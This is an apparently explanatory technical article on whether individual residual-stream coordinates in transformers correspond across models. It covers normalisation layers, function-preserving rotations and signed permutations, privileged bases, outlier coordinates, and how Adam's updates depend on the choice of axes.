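# Do individual hidden-state coordinates mean the same thing in different transformer models?

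## What is a hidden-state coordinate, and what would it mean for two models to share one?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers revises that list, and the model uses the final version to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. The number of entries in the list is the model's *width*, d, and each entry is a *coordinate*, identified by its index from 1 to d. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) analysed eleven models with widths from 768 (BERT-base) to 4,096 (LLaMA-2-7B and three others) in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*.

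Researchers often report findings about hidden-state coordinates by index, for example that coordinate 17 has unusually large values or matters for some task. The index is enough to identify the coordinate within the model they studied. Whether it identifies a corresponding coordinate in a second model depends on how transformers use their hidden states and on what counts as the same coordinate.

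### How layers read from and write to the hidden state

Each layer computes a vector from the hidden state and adds it back to the hidden state. The hidden state at a given layer is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers come in pairs called blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. If x is the hidden state entering a block, u the output of the attention layer and y the output of the MLP, the hidden state leaving the block is x + u + y.

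Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, write out the MLP of the LLaMA models in two steps:

h = RMSNorm(x + u)

y = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h )

The matrices W_gate and W_up read from the stream, and each of their rows forms a weighted sum over all d coordinates. SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function, acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. W_down writes to the stream by turning the m numbers inside the MLP back into d numbers, which are then added to the stream. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, d is 2,048 and m is 8,192. Attention follows the same pattern, with three matrices that read (for queries, keys and values) and a fourth that writes.

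Before each read, a normalisation layer rescales the hidden state. In RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models use, coordinate j becomes

n_j = g_j · x_j / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √( (1/d) Σ x_j² + ε )

and ε is a tiny constant. All coordinates share the denominator. The factor g_j is the *gain*, a learned multiplier that belongs to coordinate j alone. Take the hidden state (3, −4, 0, 0). Its RMS is 2.5, so with every gain at 1 the layer passes on (1.2, −1.6, 0, 0); raise the first gain to 2 and only the first entry changes, to 2.4. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of all coordinates beforehand and adds a learned offset at the end. Neither version moves a coordinate to a different index.

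Coordinate 17 is connected to the rest of the model only through its own weights: one column in every matrix that reads the hidden state, one row in every matrix that writes to it, and a gain in each normalisation layer. Matrix multiplication treats all coordinates alike, so swapping the weights of coordinates 17 and 203 throughout the model would leave every sum unchanged. Sweeney's single-author preprint, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), gives the example of two models with identical outputs in which coordinate 17 of one is the negative of coordinate 203 of the other.

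Within a single model, by contrast, an index refers to the same axis at every layer, because entry 17 of a layer's output is added to entry 17 of the residual stream. The logit lens, which *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) lists among the standard tools, can work only because of this. It applies the model's final output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. The content at an index may still change between layers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads erase what earlier layers wrote. Two separately trained models never add their hidden states together, so a mismatch between their indices doesn't affect how either one works.

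### Coordinates, directions and neurons

A hidden state is a point in a space with d axes, one per coordinate. The axes in which the software stores the weights form the model's *native basis*. A *direction* is any unit vector in that space, and it generally mixes many coordinates. A single coordinate corresponds to the special case of a direction that lies along one axis.

Much of the research on what hidden states encode looks for directions. The classic case comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one finds a gender direction there by subtracting one word's vector from another's, and that nothing would lead us to expect it along an axis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, put a number on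 the default expectation: if the basis is arbitrary, a feature should contribute roughly 1/√d of its magnitude to each coordinate. At a width of 4,096 that is one part in 64. Anyone watching coordinate 17 alone would then see a small slice of a great many features and the whole of none. (Trained models depart from this picture to some extent, most visibly in a few coordinates with enormous values.)

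An MLP neuron is one of the m numbers inside the MLP. Unlike a residual-stream coordinate, it is tied to its axis, because the nonlinear function acts on each of these numbers separately. For example, ReLU, the simplest such function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are turned clockwise by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged because neither is negative, so in the original axes the point is still (1, −1). Applying ReLU in different axes therefore gives a different result. The residual stream has no such step, since layers only add to it and take weighted sums from it.

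Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis *privileged* when something in the architecture makes its axes special, and they reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. MLP activations meet this definition, but the residual stream does not. Other researchers call a basis privileged if its axes differ detectably from random directions, whatever the cause. The second definition is more useful here because training might favour some axes that the architecture does not single out.

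The literature calls residual coordinates "channels", "dimensions", "units" and even "neurons", so a paper on "neurons" may be about either residual coordinates or MLP neurons. A fixed axis also doesn't imply a fixed index. One can reorder an MLP's neurons, along with their weights, without changing the MLP's output, because the output is a sum over neurons. Sweeney notes that this ordering is independent of the ordering of the residual coordinates, so relabelling the residual coordinates leaves the MLP's internal activations unchanged.

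### Three claims that sound alike

People who ask whether two models "share" a coordinate may have any of three things in mind:

1. *Index agreement.* Coordinate i in model A corresponds to coordinate i in model B.
2. *Matched coordinates.* For a given coordinate in model A, a search through all the coordinates of model B finds one that behaves like it.
3. *Privileged axes.* The native axes of a model are more meaningful than random directions in the same space.

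An axis can be "more meaningful" in two senses. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, separate *convergence*, where an axis recurs in independently trained systems, from *content*, where an axis lines up with something a person can interpret, such as grammatical number. We can test for convergence without a theory of meaning, but to test for content we need an outside standard to compare the axis with.

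Two invented models with four coordinates each are enough to distinguish the claims. The table gives their hidden states for four kinds of token. Its last column shows model A's hidden states again, using a different set of perpendicular axes.

| Token | Model A | Model B | Model A in rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a digit | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
| a French word | (0, 5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (2.5, −2.5, 2.5, −2.5) |
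| a quotation mark | (0, 0, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (2.5, 2.5, −2.5, −2.5) |
| a past-tense verb | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 5, 0, 0) | (2.5, −2.5, −2.5, 2.5) |

None of the four coordinates in model A matches the coordinate with the same index in model B. For example, coordinate 1 responds to digits in A and to French in B. But a search across indices finds a match for each coordinate. A's 1 matches B's 3 with the sign reversed, A's 2 matches B's 1, A's 3 matches B's 4, and A's 4 matches B's 2. Each pair has a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 across the four tokens.

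The native axes are also privileged. The rotation preserves all lengths and distances, so model A's hidden states have the same geometry in both columns. But after the rotation, no single coordinate identifies a kind of token, and the first coordinate is 2.5 for every token. The best correlation between one of model A's coordinates and one of model B's also drops from 1 to about 0.58.

Two models can also agree at every index purely because of a shared history, even if none of their axes singles out anything. For example, if someone stores model A in its rotated axes and then duplicates the file, the two copies will agree at every index.

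This matters for reading the experiments. de Varda and colleagues compared 12 language models from six families and found that native axes line up with one another across models somewhat better than randomly rotated axes do. Their procedure takes each coordinate of one model and looks for its most correlated partner anywhere in the other. The partner's index plays no part in the score, and several coordinates may end up with the same partner. The result is evidence for matched coordinates and privileged axes, and one could scramble the indices of every model in the study without altering it. (A search over hundreds of candidates will also always return *some* best match, which is why they scored the pairs on sentences that the search had not used.)

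Attention heads are a familiar parallel to hidden-state coordinates. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head separately computes which earlier tokens to draw on. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the small model Pythia-14m attach adjectives to their nouns. If the model were retrained from a different random start, there would be basically no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this again, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, although the order of the layers is not. The function can still carry over. Trott searched four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds each, for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, identifying them by this behavior rather than by their number. They emerged at very similar points in training across seeds of the same model. If anything,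 the case for coordinates is weaker than the case for heads, because each head computes its own attention pattern and so is a real part of the architecture however it is numbered, while a residual coordinate need not be a natural part of anything.

### What depends on the answer

Lists of important coordinates are the most obvious case. Mao and colleagues report that a single coordinate, number 894, at the input to an early MLP in LLaMA-3.2-1B controls whether that MLP produces *massive activations*, which are values that can reach about 400. They fed the MLP random vectors and moved the largest entry around. At position 894 it set off the massive outputs; at positions 0 and 1742 it did not. They claim a fixed position only for a particular model, which is the right scope. (They also count from zero, as most software does, so their 894 is the 895th entry. It is an easy way to be off by one.)

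Other lists are narrower than they look. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) identifies 107 of the 5,376 coordinates at one layer of one model as "essential", meaning essential to a probe, a small classifier that is trained on the hidden states and predicts a halting decision on 48 questions. The probe stays just as accurate when the other 5,269 coordinates are set to zero, but the model may still use them. The researchers also pruned greedily, starting from the least important coordinate, and a different order might have left a different set.

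Within one model, such lists can at least be checked against each other. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) locates the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B at coordinates 1415 and 2533. Dewage and colleagues examined the same model's attention weights rather than its activations, and found that coordinate 2533 stood out in the query matrices of all 32 layers. Since two different methods found the same coordinate, there is decent evidence that it is unusual in that model. Looking up coordinate 2533 in another model assumes index agreement between the two models.

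Anyone who moves a tool from one model to another makes the same assumption. A steering vector is a direction added to the hidden state to change a model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites hidden states as sparse combinations of learned directions. Edits to a model's weights are also often tied to particular coordinates. All of these are arrays of numbers in the native basis of the model they came from, and they will load without an error in a second model of the same width. In the table above, adding (1, 0, 0, 0) pushes model A towards its digit state but pushes model B towards French. Pushing model B towards its digit state requires adding (0, 0, −1, 0) instead.

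Sweeney tested what happens when weights are moved between models on the wrong assumption that their coordinates match. He relabelled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B and flipped some of their signs without changing the function the model computes. He then copied over a small add-on to the weights that he had trained on the original model for sentiment classification. The add-on scored 0.945 in the original model but only 0.622 when copied by index into the relabelled one, compared with 0.525 for the model without any add-on. When he adjusted it for the relabelling, it scored 0.944. Because he introduced the mismatch deliberately between otherwise identical models, the experiment isolates the effect of the indices but doesn't show how often natural pairs of models are mismatched.

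Several recent projects transfer directions between different models without assuming that their coordinates match. They run the same text through both models and fit a matrix that predicts one model's hidden states from the other's. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used a *Procrustes fit*, the rotation that brings the two sets of hidden states as close together as possible. The translated steering vectors kept much of the effect of vectors computed directly in the target model. *VERS* (2026) transferred a steering direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to larger models in the family, up to 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened their reasoning at every size tested, though with a strength tuned separately for each model.

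Steering directions and probes need different rules to move between models, even with a fitted map. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits one map from model A to model B and another from B to A. A steering direction goes through the forward map because it is a displacement of the hidden state. A probe takes a hidden state and returns a score, so using A's probe on model B means first translating B's hidden states into A's terms. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the reverse map. Applied to the same vector, the two rules give the same result when the map is a pure rotation, but not in general.

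## Why can a model's coordinates be changed without changing what it computes?

Swapping coordinates 17 and 203 throughout a model, along with their weights, leaves its outputs the same. A change like this, which alters a model's internal coordinates but not its outputs, is called a *function-preserving change*. In most transformers, one can even turn every coordinate into a mixture of all the others without changing the probability of any next token. The range of such changes depends mainly on the normalisation layers, so this section starts with the simplest kind of layer.

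### Rotating the residual stream

A *rotation* is a change of axes that preserves all lengths and angles. Reflections count as rotations here. Its matrix Q is d × d, and the transpose Qᵀ undoes it, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix.

Take a hidden state with two coordinates, h = (3, 4), and a row of weights w = (1, 0) in some matrix that reads it. The weighted sum is 3. Now rotate the hidden state with

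Q = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]]

Its new coordinates are Qh = (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4, −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4) = (5, 0). Rotating the row of weights in the same way gives Qw = (0.6, −0.8), and the weighted sum is 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 0 = 3, as before. No information has been lost, although the second coordinate has fallen from 4 to 0 and looks inactive for this token. The row (0, 1), which gives 4 in the original model, becomes (0.8, 0.6) and still gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

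What a layer writes to the hidden state can be rotated in the same way. Suppose a layer adds (1, 2) to the original hidden state, making it (4, 6). In the rotated model, the layer must add Q(1, 2) = (2.2, 0.4), which changes the hidden state from (5, 0) to (7.2, 0.4), and this equals Q(4, 6). The first row of weights now gives 0.6 × 7.2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 4, the same value as in the original model.

Rotating a whole transformer means applying these two rules everywhere, including to the embedding at the start and the *unembedding* at the end. The unembedding is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token.

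| Part of the model | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding (and position embedding, if the model adds one) | e | Qe |
| Matrices that read: queries, keys, values, MLP gate and up | W | WQᵀ |
| Matrices that write: attention output, MLP down | W | QW |
| Bias of a matrix that writes | b | Qb |
| Unembedding | U | UQᵀ |

In the rotated model, a token's hidden state starts at Qh instead of h. If it is still Qh when it reaches some layer, the matrices that read it compute WQᵀQh = Wh, as in the original model, so the queries, keys, values, attention patterns and MLP neurons are all the same. The matrix that writes then produces Q times the original output, and adding this to Qh gives Q times the original sum. The next layer therefore also receives a rotated copy of the original hidden state. This continues up to the unembedding, where UQᵀQh = Uh, so the logits are the same.

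Every layer has to use the same Q because skip connections add each layer's output to the hidden state that entered it (van Nierop, 2024, *Transformer models are gauge invariant*). If layers 5 and 6 used different axes, the sum would be meaningless. Giving each layer its own rotation would require an extra matrix in every skip connection.

This leaves the normalisation layer that stands between the stream and each matrix that reads it. RMSNorm without gains causes no difficulty, because it divides the hidden state by a number that depends only on the sum of the squared coordinates. That sum is 9 + 16 = 25 for (3, 4) and 25 + 0 = 25 for (5, 0), so the RMS is 3.54 in both cases. The normalised vectors are (0.85, 1.13) and (1.41, 0), and the second is Q times the first. In symbols,

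RMSNorm(Qh) = Q · RMSNorm(h)

Normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising.

RMSNorm also limits the freedom to rotations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) points out that purely linear parts of a network permit any invertible matrix, as long as a neighbouring part undoes it. With RMSNorm, however, doubling the first coordinate would multiply the RMS of (3, 4) by 1.44 and leave the RMS of (0, 4) unchanged. No fixed adjustment to the weights can compensate for a factor that varies from token to token.

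Multiplying the whole stream by one positive number is the exception. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) includes this among its function-preserving changes, since RMSNorm divides the number out again (apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε). The massive activations of about 400 that Mao and colleagues found in LLaMA-3.2-1B are therefore large only compared with other values in that model. Rescaling the stream could make them 40 or 4,000 without changing the text the model produces.

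### Gains and how to absorb them

Trained RMSNorm layers do have gains. Suppose the two-coordinate model's gains are 2 and 1. (The numbers below omit the division by the RMS, which is the same in both versions.) The gains turn the original hidden state (3, 4) into (6, 4), so the rotated model should produce Q(6, 4) = (6.8, −2.4). But its hidden state is (5, 0), which the same gains turn into (10, 0). No other pair of gains would work, because no multiplier turns 0 into −2.4.

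The mistake carries over to the next matrix. The row (0, 1) gives 4 in the original model, while its rotated version, (0.8, 0.6), gives 8. (The row (1, 0) happens to give 6 in both, which is a coincidence of these numbers.) If D is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, the operation that the rotated model needs is

QDQᵀ = [[1.36, −0.48], [−0.48, 1.64]]

The two entries of −0.48 mix the coordinates with each other, and a list of gains has no place to store them.

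The solution is to *absorb* the gains into the next matrix before rotating. Multiplying a coordinate by 2 and then by a weight of 1 is the same as multiplying it by a weight of 2. In the example, the row (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), the row (0, 1) is unchanged, and both gains become 1. Rotating the new rows gives (1.2, −1.6) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying these rows by (5, 0) gives 6 and 4, the same as in the original model.

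Li and Shen fold the gains of every normalisation layer in a transformer into the weight matrices that follow it. The gains before an attention layer go into the query, key and value matrices, those before an MLP go into its gate and up matrices, and those of the final normalisation layer go into the unembedding. Models that use a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding need two separate matrices afterwards, because only the unembedding includes the gains.

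So gains don't tie this kind of model to its original axes. One can even put the gains back after the rotation. Dividing the rotated rows by the original gains of 2 and 1 gives (0.6, −1.6) and (0.4, 0.6). These new rows, applied to (10, 0), again give 6 and 4. The resulting model has the same gains and outputs as the original, but different axes.

### LayerNorm also subtracts the mean

LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, which is 3.5 for (3, 4). This leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which becomes (−1, 1) after the division. The same steps turn the rotated hidden state (5, 0) into (1, −1), but preserving the computation would require Q(−1, 1) = (0.2, 1.4). The results differ because a rotation generally changes the average of the coordinates, even though it preserves length.

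Subtracting the average removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, ..., 1). Rotations that leave this direction in place are therefore harmless, as van Nierop observes. With three coordinates, one of them is

[[2/3, −1/3, 2/3], [2/3, 2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3, 2/3]]

It turns (3, 0, 0) into (2, 2, −1). The average is still 1, but the value that was in one coordinate is now spread across three. At width d, there are (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 independent ways to turn the axes like this. For GPT-2, whose width is 768, that is 293,761. Van Nierop gives no rule for the gains, so his result applies to LayerNorm without them.

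One can lift even this restriction by converting LayerNorm into RMSNorm. Both Li and Shen and Theus and colleagues describe the conversion and credit it to earlier work by Ashkboos and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the average from everything that enters the stream. This means multiplying the embeddings, the matrices that write and their biases by C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 11ᵀ is the matrix filled with ones.
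2. The hidden state now always averages zero, so LayerNorm's own subtraction has no effect. Replace the layer with RMSNorm.
3. Absorb the gains into the next matrix W, as before. LayerNorm's offset β becomes an addition of Wβ to that matrix's bias.

Removing the average doesn't change the model's output, because every matrix that reads the stream, including the unembedding, comes after a LayerNorm that would have removed it anyway. In the example, the converted model stores (−0.5, 0.5) instead of (3, 4). Rotation turns this into (0.1, 0.7), and RMSNorm turns that into (0.2, 1.4), the correct answer that LayerNorm did not produce. After the conversion, any rotation preserves what the model computes. This adds less freedom than it seems to, because the converted stream has no component along the all-ones direction and occupies only the d − 1 dimensions that van Nierop's rotations already act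 on.

### What is possible with the gains left in place

A list of coordinates from one version of a model generally can't be carried over to a rotated version. For example, setting the second coordinate of (3, 4) to zero gives (3, 0). In the rotated axes, (3, 4) is (5, 0) and (3, 0) is (1.8, −2.4), so the same edit changes both coordinates. Sweeney proves that the only rotations that always turn zeroing some coordinates into zeroing the same number of coordinates are *signed permutations*, which reorder the coordinates and may flip some of their signs.

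Sweeney's main theorem also leads to signed permutations. It covers the case where the gains stay in the normalisation layers and move with their coordinates. With RMSNorm, every signed permutation then leaves the model's computation unchanged, and if the gains are distinct enough, no other rotation does. With LayerNorm, the allowed rotations are the reorderings of the coordinates, with or without flipping every sign at once.

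The RMSNorm part has a short proof. Let g_j be the gain of coordinate j in the original model and g′_i the gain of coordinate i in the rotated one. Applying the gains before the rotation must give the same result as applying the new gains after it. Written out for each entry of Q, this means

(g′_i − g_j) · Q_ij = 0

So new coordinate i can depend on old coordinate j only if their gains are equal. In the example, the first row of Q mixes coordinates with gains 2 and 1, and no single new gain equals both. The condition must hold in every normalisation layer, so two old coordinates can be mixed only if their gains are equal in all of them. If no two coordinates have equal gains in every layer, each row of Q has only one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1 because a rotation preserves lengths.

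Under RMSNorm, flipping the sign of a hidden-state coordinate doesn't change what the model computes, as long as the weights that read that coordinate also change sign. RMSNorm squares the coordinates to calculate its scaling factor, so their signs don't affect it, and the gain can stay the same. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on their signs. For example, flipping only the second coordinate of (3, 4) moves the average from 3.5 to −0.5, so the subtraction gives (3.5, −3.5) instead of the required (−0.5, −0.5). Flipping every coordinate also flips the sign of the average, so the computation stays the same if the offsets β and the weights that read the hidden state change sign too.

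A model with four coordinates has 384 equivalent labellings under RMSNorm (24 orders times 16 sign patterns) and 48 under LayerNorm. At a width of 4,096, there are 2^4,096 sign patterns alone under RMSNorm.

Sweeney checked whether real gains are distinct enough in five public checkpoints: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-360M, and one version of TinyLlama. Ties within a single layer are common. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 345 of the 2,048 coordinates have exactly the same gain. But no two coordinates have the same gain in all 33 of that model's normalisation layers, and no pair ties in every layer of the other four checkpoints either. He counted only exact ties, but mixing two coordinates with nearly equal gains in every layer would change the outputs very little. The condition fails completely in a new model, because gains usually start at 1.

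The theorem covers only changes that pass unaltered through the normalisation layers, and Sweeney says that it does not describe every set of weights that gives the same outputs. Absorbing the gains also allows all the other rotations.

### Checks on real models

Sweeney applied random relabellings to seven public models and compared the logits before and after. Each language model received five short prompts, and the image model ViT received five random images. Two more tests deliberately broke the relabelling rules. One flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm. The other added biases to two of TinyLlama's writing matrices, then relabelled everything except those biases.

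| Model | Normalisation | Change | Largest difference in any logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000101 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000086 |
| T5-small | RMSNorm type | signed permutation | 0.000076 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | signed permutation | 0.000074 |
| BERT-base | LayerNorm | permutation | 0.000023 |
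| ViT-B/16 | LayerNorm | permutation | 0.000004 |
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | independent sign flips | 105.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B with added biases | RMSNorm | biases not relabelled | 10.1 |

Small differences remain in the successful cases because computers round, and the relabelled model adds the same numbers in a different order. The algebra already guarantees the result, so the test mainly shows that the code matches the algebra. Five prompts are enough for that, though they would be a very small sample for an empirical claim. A mistake would have been obvious, since the smaller of the two failures produced a difference almost 80,000 times the largest rounding error.

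The same relabellings make a list of coordinates useless unless its indices are translated too. Sweeney took steering vectors for three behaviours in TinyLlama (positive sentiment, flattery of the user and refusal) and used the correct rule to transfer them to a relabelled copy. Their average effect differed by less than 0.00003 from the original. But the ten largest coordinates of each vector before and after the transfer shared only 0 to 0.05 indices on average, and two random sets of ten from 2,048 coordinates would share about 0.05. In another test, on four models, he ranked coordinates by how strongly they influenced the output. None of the original top ten indices were in the top ten after relabelling, but all ten matched once he translated them.

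Signs matter as much as order, although alignment tools such as Git Re-Basin search only for reorderings. Sweeney also tested the sentiment add-on for Qwen2.5-1.5B with the correct order but no sign flips. It scored 0.523, no better than the model without an add-on and worse than copying by index. With TinyLlama, the correct order alone helped a little, scoring 0.795 compared with 0.770 for copying by index and 0.740 for no add-on. Only the full signed permutation recovered the original score of 0.950.

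Flipped signs also make it harder to recover an unknown relabelling from the models' activations. The natural method pairs coordinates to make their correlations as high as possible, but it misses flipped coordinates because each has a correlation of −1 with its true partner. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this method found just under half of the pairs. Matching by the absolute value of the correlation, then using the sign to identify flips, found all of them. On TinyLlama, this took only 22 tokens of text. However, these tests compared each model with an exact copy whose coordinates had been relabelled and sign-flipped, and matching separately trained models is much harder.

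### Practical uses of rotation

In 2024 Ashkboos and colleagues published two tools, SliceGPT and QuaRot, that depend on this freedom to change coordinates. According to Sweeney, both absorb RMSNorm's gains and then use the fact that RMSNorm without gains commutes with a rotation.

SliceGPT makes models smaller by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices. Deleting a native coordinate discards whatever the model stored there, so SliceGPT first rotates to axes that make some coordinates nearly redundant. In the worked example, the rotation moved everything into the first coordinate, so for that hidden state the second could be deleted without losing information.

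QuaRot stores and processes a model's numbers in four bits each, which allows at most 16 different levels. A few very large values make this difficult. If the levels have to stretch from −100 to 100, they lie about 13 apart, and in a hidden state such as (100, 2, −1, 3), the 2 and the 3 round to the same level. But the outlier depends on the choice of axes. The rotation from the table of toy models in the previous section turns this state into (52, 47, 50, 51), so the levels only have to reach 52 and the gaps between them are about half as wide.

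Rotations also help to merge models. Averaging the weights of two models makes sense only if their coordinates match, and without alignment the loss usually rises steeply along the path between their weights. Theus and colleagues aligned pairs of models by searching for a single rotation of the residual stream, together with reorderings of the MLP neurons and attention heads. They found paths with little or no rise in loss between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between vision transformers. Li and Shen adjusted both models instead of one, and reported almost no rise for language models with 160 million parameters and a small rise for models with billions. Both methods tuned the alignment to lower the loss along the path and changed much more than the axes of the residual stream, so we can't tell from these results how much of the original mismatch was due to rotation.

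### Architectures that block rotation

Absorbing the gains requires a matrix directly after the normalisation layer. Models that normalise the stream before each read, as Li and Shen assume, always have one. BERT instead adds a layer's output to the stream and then normalises the sum, so the gains act on the stream itself. The next skip connection passes the result along without a matrix that could absorb the gains.

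The same problem arises if a model normalises each layer's output, with gains, just before adding it to the stream. Suppose the output is (3, 4) and the gains are 2 and 1. The rotated model would have to add a multiple of (6.8, −2.4), but it can only add a multiple of (1, 0). Moving the gains into the matrix that produces the output doesn't help, because normalisation comes after that matrix. The layer would then divide by the RMS of (6, 4), which is 5.10, instead of the RMS of (3, 4), which is 3.54. An extra matrix after the normalisation would fix this but change the architecture.

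Reordering the coordinates of these models still leaves their computation unchanged, whether they use LayerNorm or RMSNorm, as long as each gain moves with its coordinate. With RMSNorm, the signs of coordinates can also be flipped. Sweeney's proof covers BERT's arrangement, and BERT passed his test. The numbering of the axes in such a model is therefore still arbitrary, even though the axes themselves are not once the gains differ.

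### What equal outputs leave open

All of these changes rewrite a finished model. They show that nobody could work out a model's axes from its outputs, but they don't show which of the equivalent versions training tends to produce. Training can depend on the axes even where the function doesn't. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) had an optimiser take its steps in rotated axes, choosing new rotations as training went on. They report training language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as with AdamW, a standard optimiser. This shows that two ways of training can differ even if the model could represent the same functions in either set of axes. Because the rotation kept changing, the speed-up is not evidence about the native axes in particular.

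Two separately trained models also compute different functions. The theorem relates models that compute the same function, so it doesn't guarantee that any relabelling, signed or not, will turn one model into the other.

The models' outputs alone also can't settle which coordinates correspond. In Sweeney's argument, a rule uses only the outputs of models A and B to find which coordinate of B matches coordinate 17 of A. Suppose the rule gives 203. Now relabel B so that its old coordinate 203 becomes coordinate 5. B's outputs are the same, so the rule still gives 203, although the answer should now be 5. A rule that gets this right has to use something besides the outputs, such as the models' weights, their hidden states or a record of how they were made.

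## Does training favour particular axes anyway?

A rotated model computes the same thing as the original, so there is no theoretical reason for any residual coordinate to stand out. Yet while trying to run large models at lower numerical precision, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. In their 2023 work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues asked why these *outlier coordinates* exist, since a feature is very unlikely to line up with a single axis by chance.

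### How to measure whether the axes matter

They trained a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. On a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. The cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so they also measured *kurtosis*, which doesn't need one:

κ = mean of (x_j − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x_j − μ)²)²

Both means are taken over the coordinates of one hidden state, and μ is the average coordinate. The fourth power gives extreme values very heavy weight. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, their kurtosis is 3. Changing one of 1,280 such coordinates to 20 raises the kurtosis to about 74.

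Arbitrary axes should also produce a kurtosis of 3. Drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector gives a random direction. A hidden state that adds up features in random directions is therefore a sum of normal draws, which is itself normal. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher than 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same hidden states.

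A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are privileged, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, because each coordinate could carry a separate feature and still have normally distributed values. In practice the measure detects outliers, so it would miss axes that are privileged in ways that don't produce them.

### Normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, because it is the one step in the model's computation that treats the native axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The new model performed just as well, and its kurtosis was if anything higher.

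Rounding was another possible reason for training to favour particular axes. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a large one, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model changed its loss by less than changing the random seed does.

The researchers then built rotations into the model during training. In one version, every layer applied the same random rotation when it wrote to the stream and undid it when it read, so the stream used different axes from the layers' weights. In a second version, every read and write had its own random rotation. Both versions learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both.

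With the shared rotation, however, the outliers had only moved to different axes. When the researchers undid the rotation and measured the hidden states in the axes of the stored weights, the kurtosis was about as high as in the ordinary model. With independent rotations, it was only slightly raised. So outliers appear in the axes of the stored weights, and they become large only if many layers share those axes.

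This pointed to the optimiser, the rule that changes the weights during training. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely remaining cause but said they had not proved its role.

### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

At each training step, the computer calculates a gradient g for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a fixed multiple of g. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, one of g and one of g²:

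m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the averages discount older values, and ε is a tiny constant. Adam also corrects both averages early in training, when they are close to their starting value of zero. Dividing by √v gives every weight its own step size.

Suppose two weights that read the stream have the gradient (3, 4). The rotation in the previous section's example turns this into (5, 0). With η = 0.1, the first step subtracts the following amounts:

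| Optimiser | Step in the original axes | Step in the rotated axes | Rotated step, turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Adam | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0.08) |

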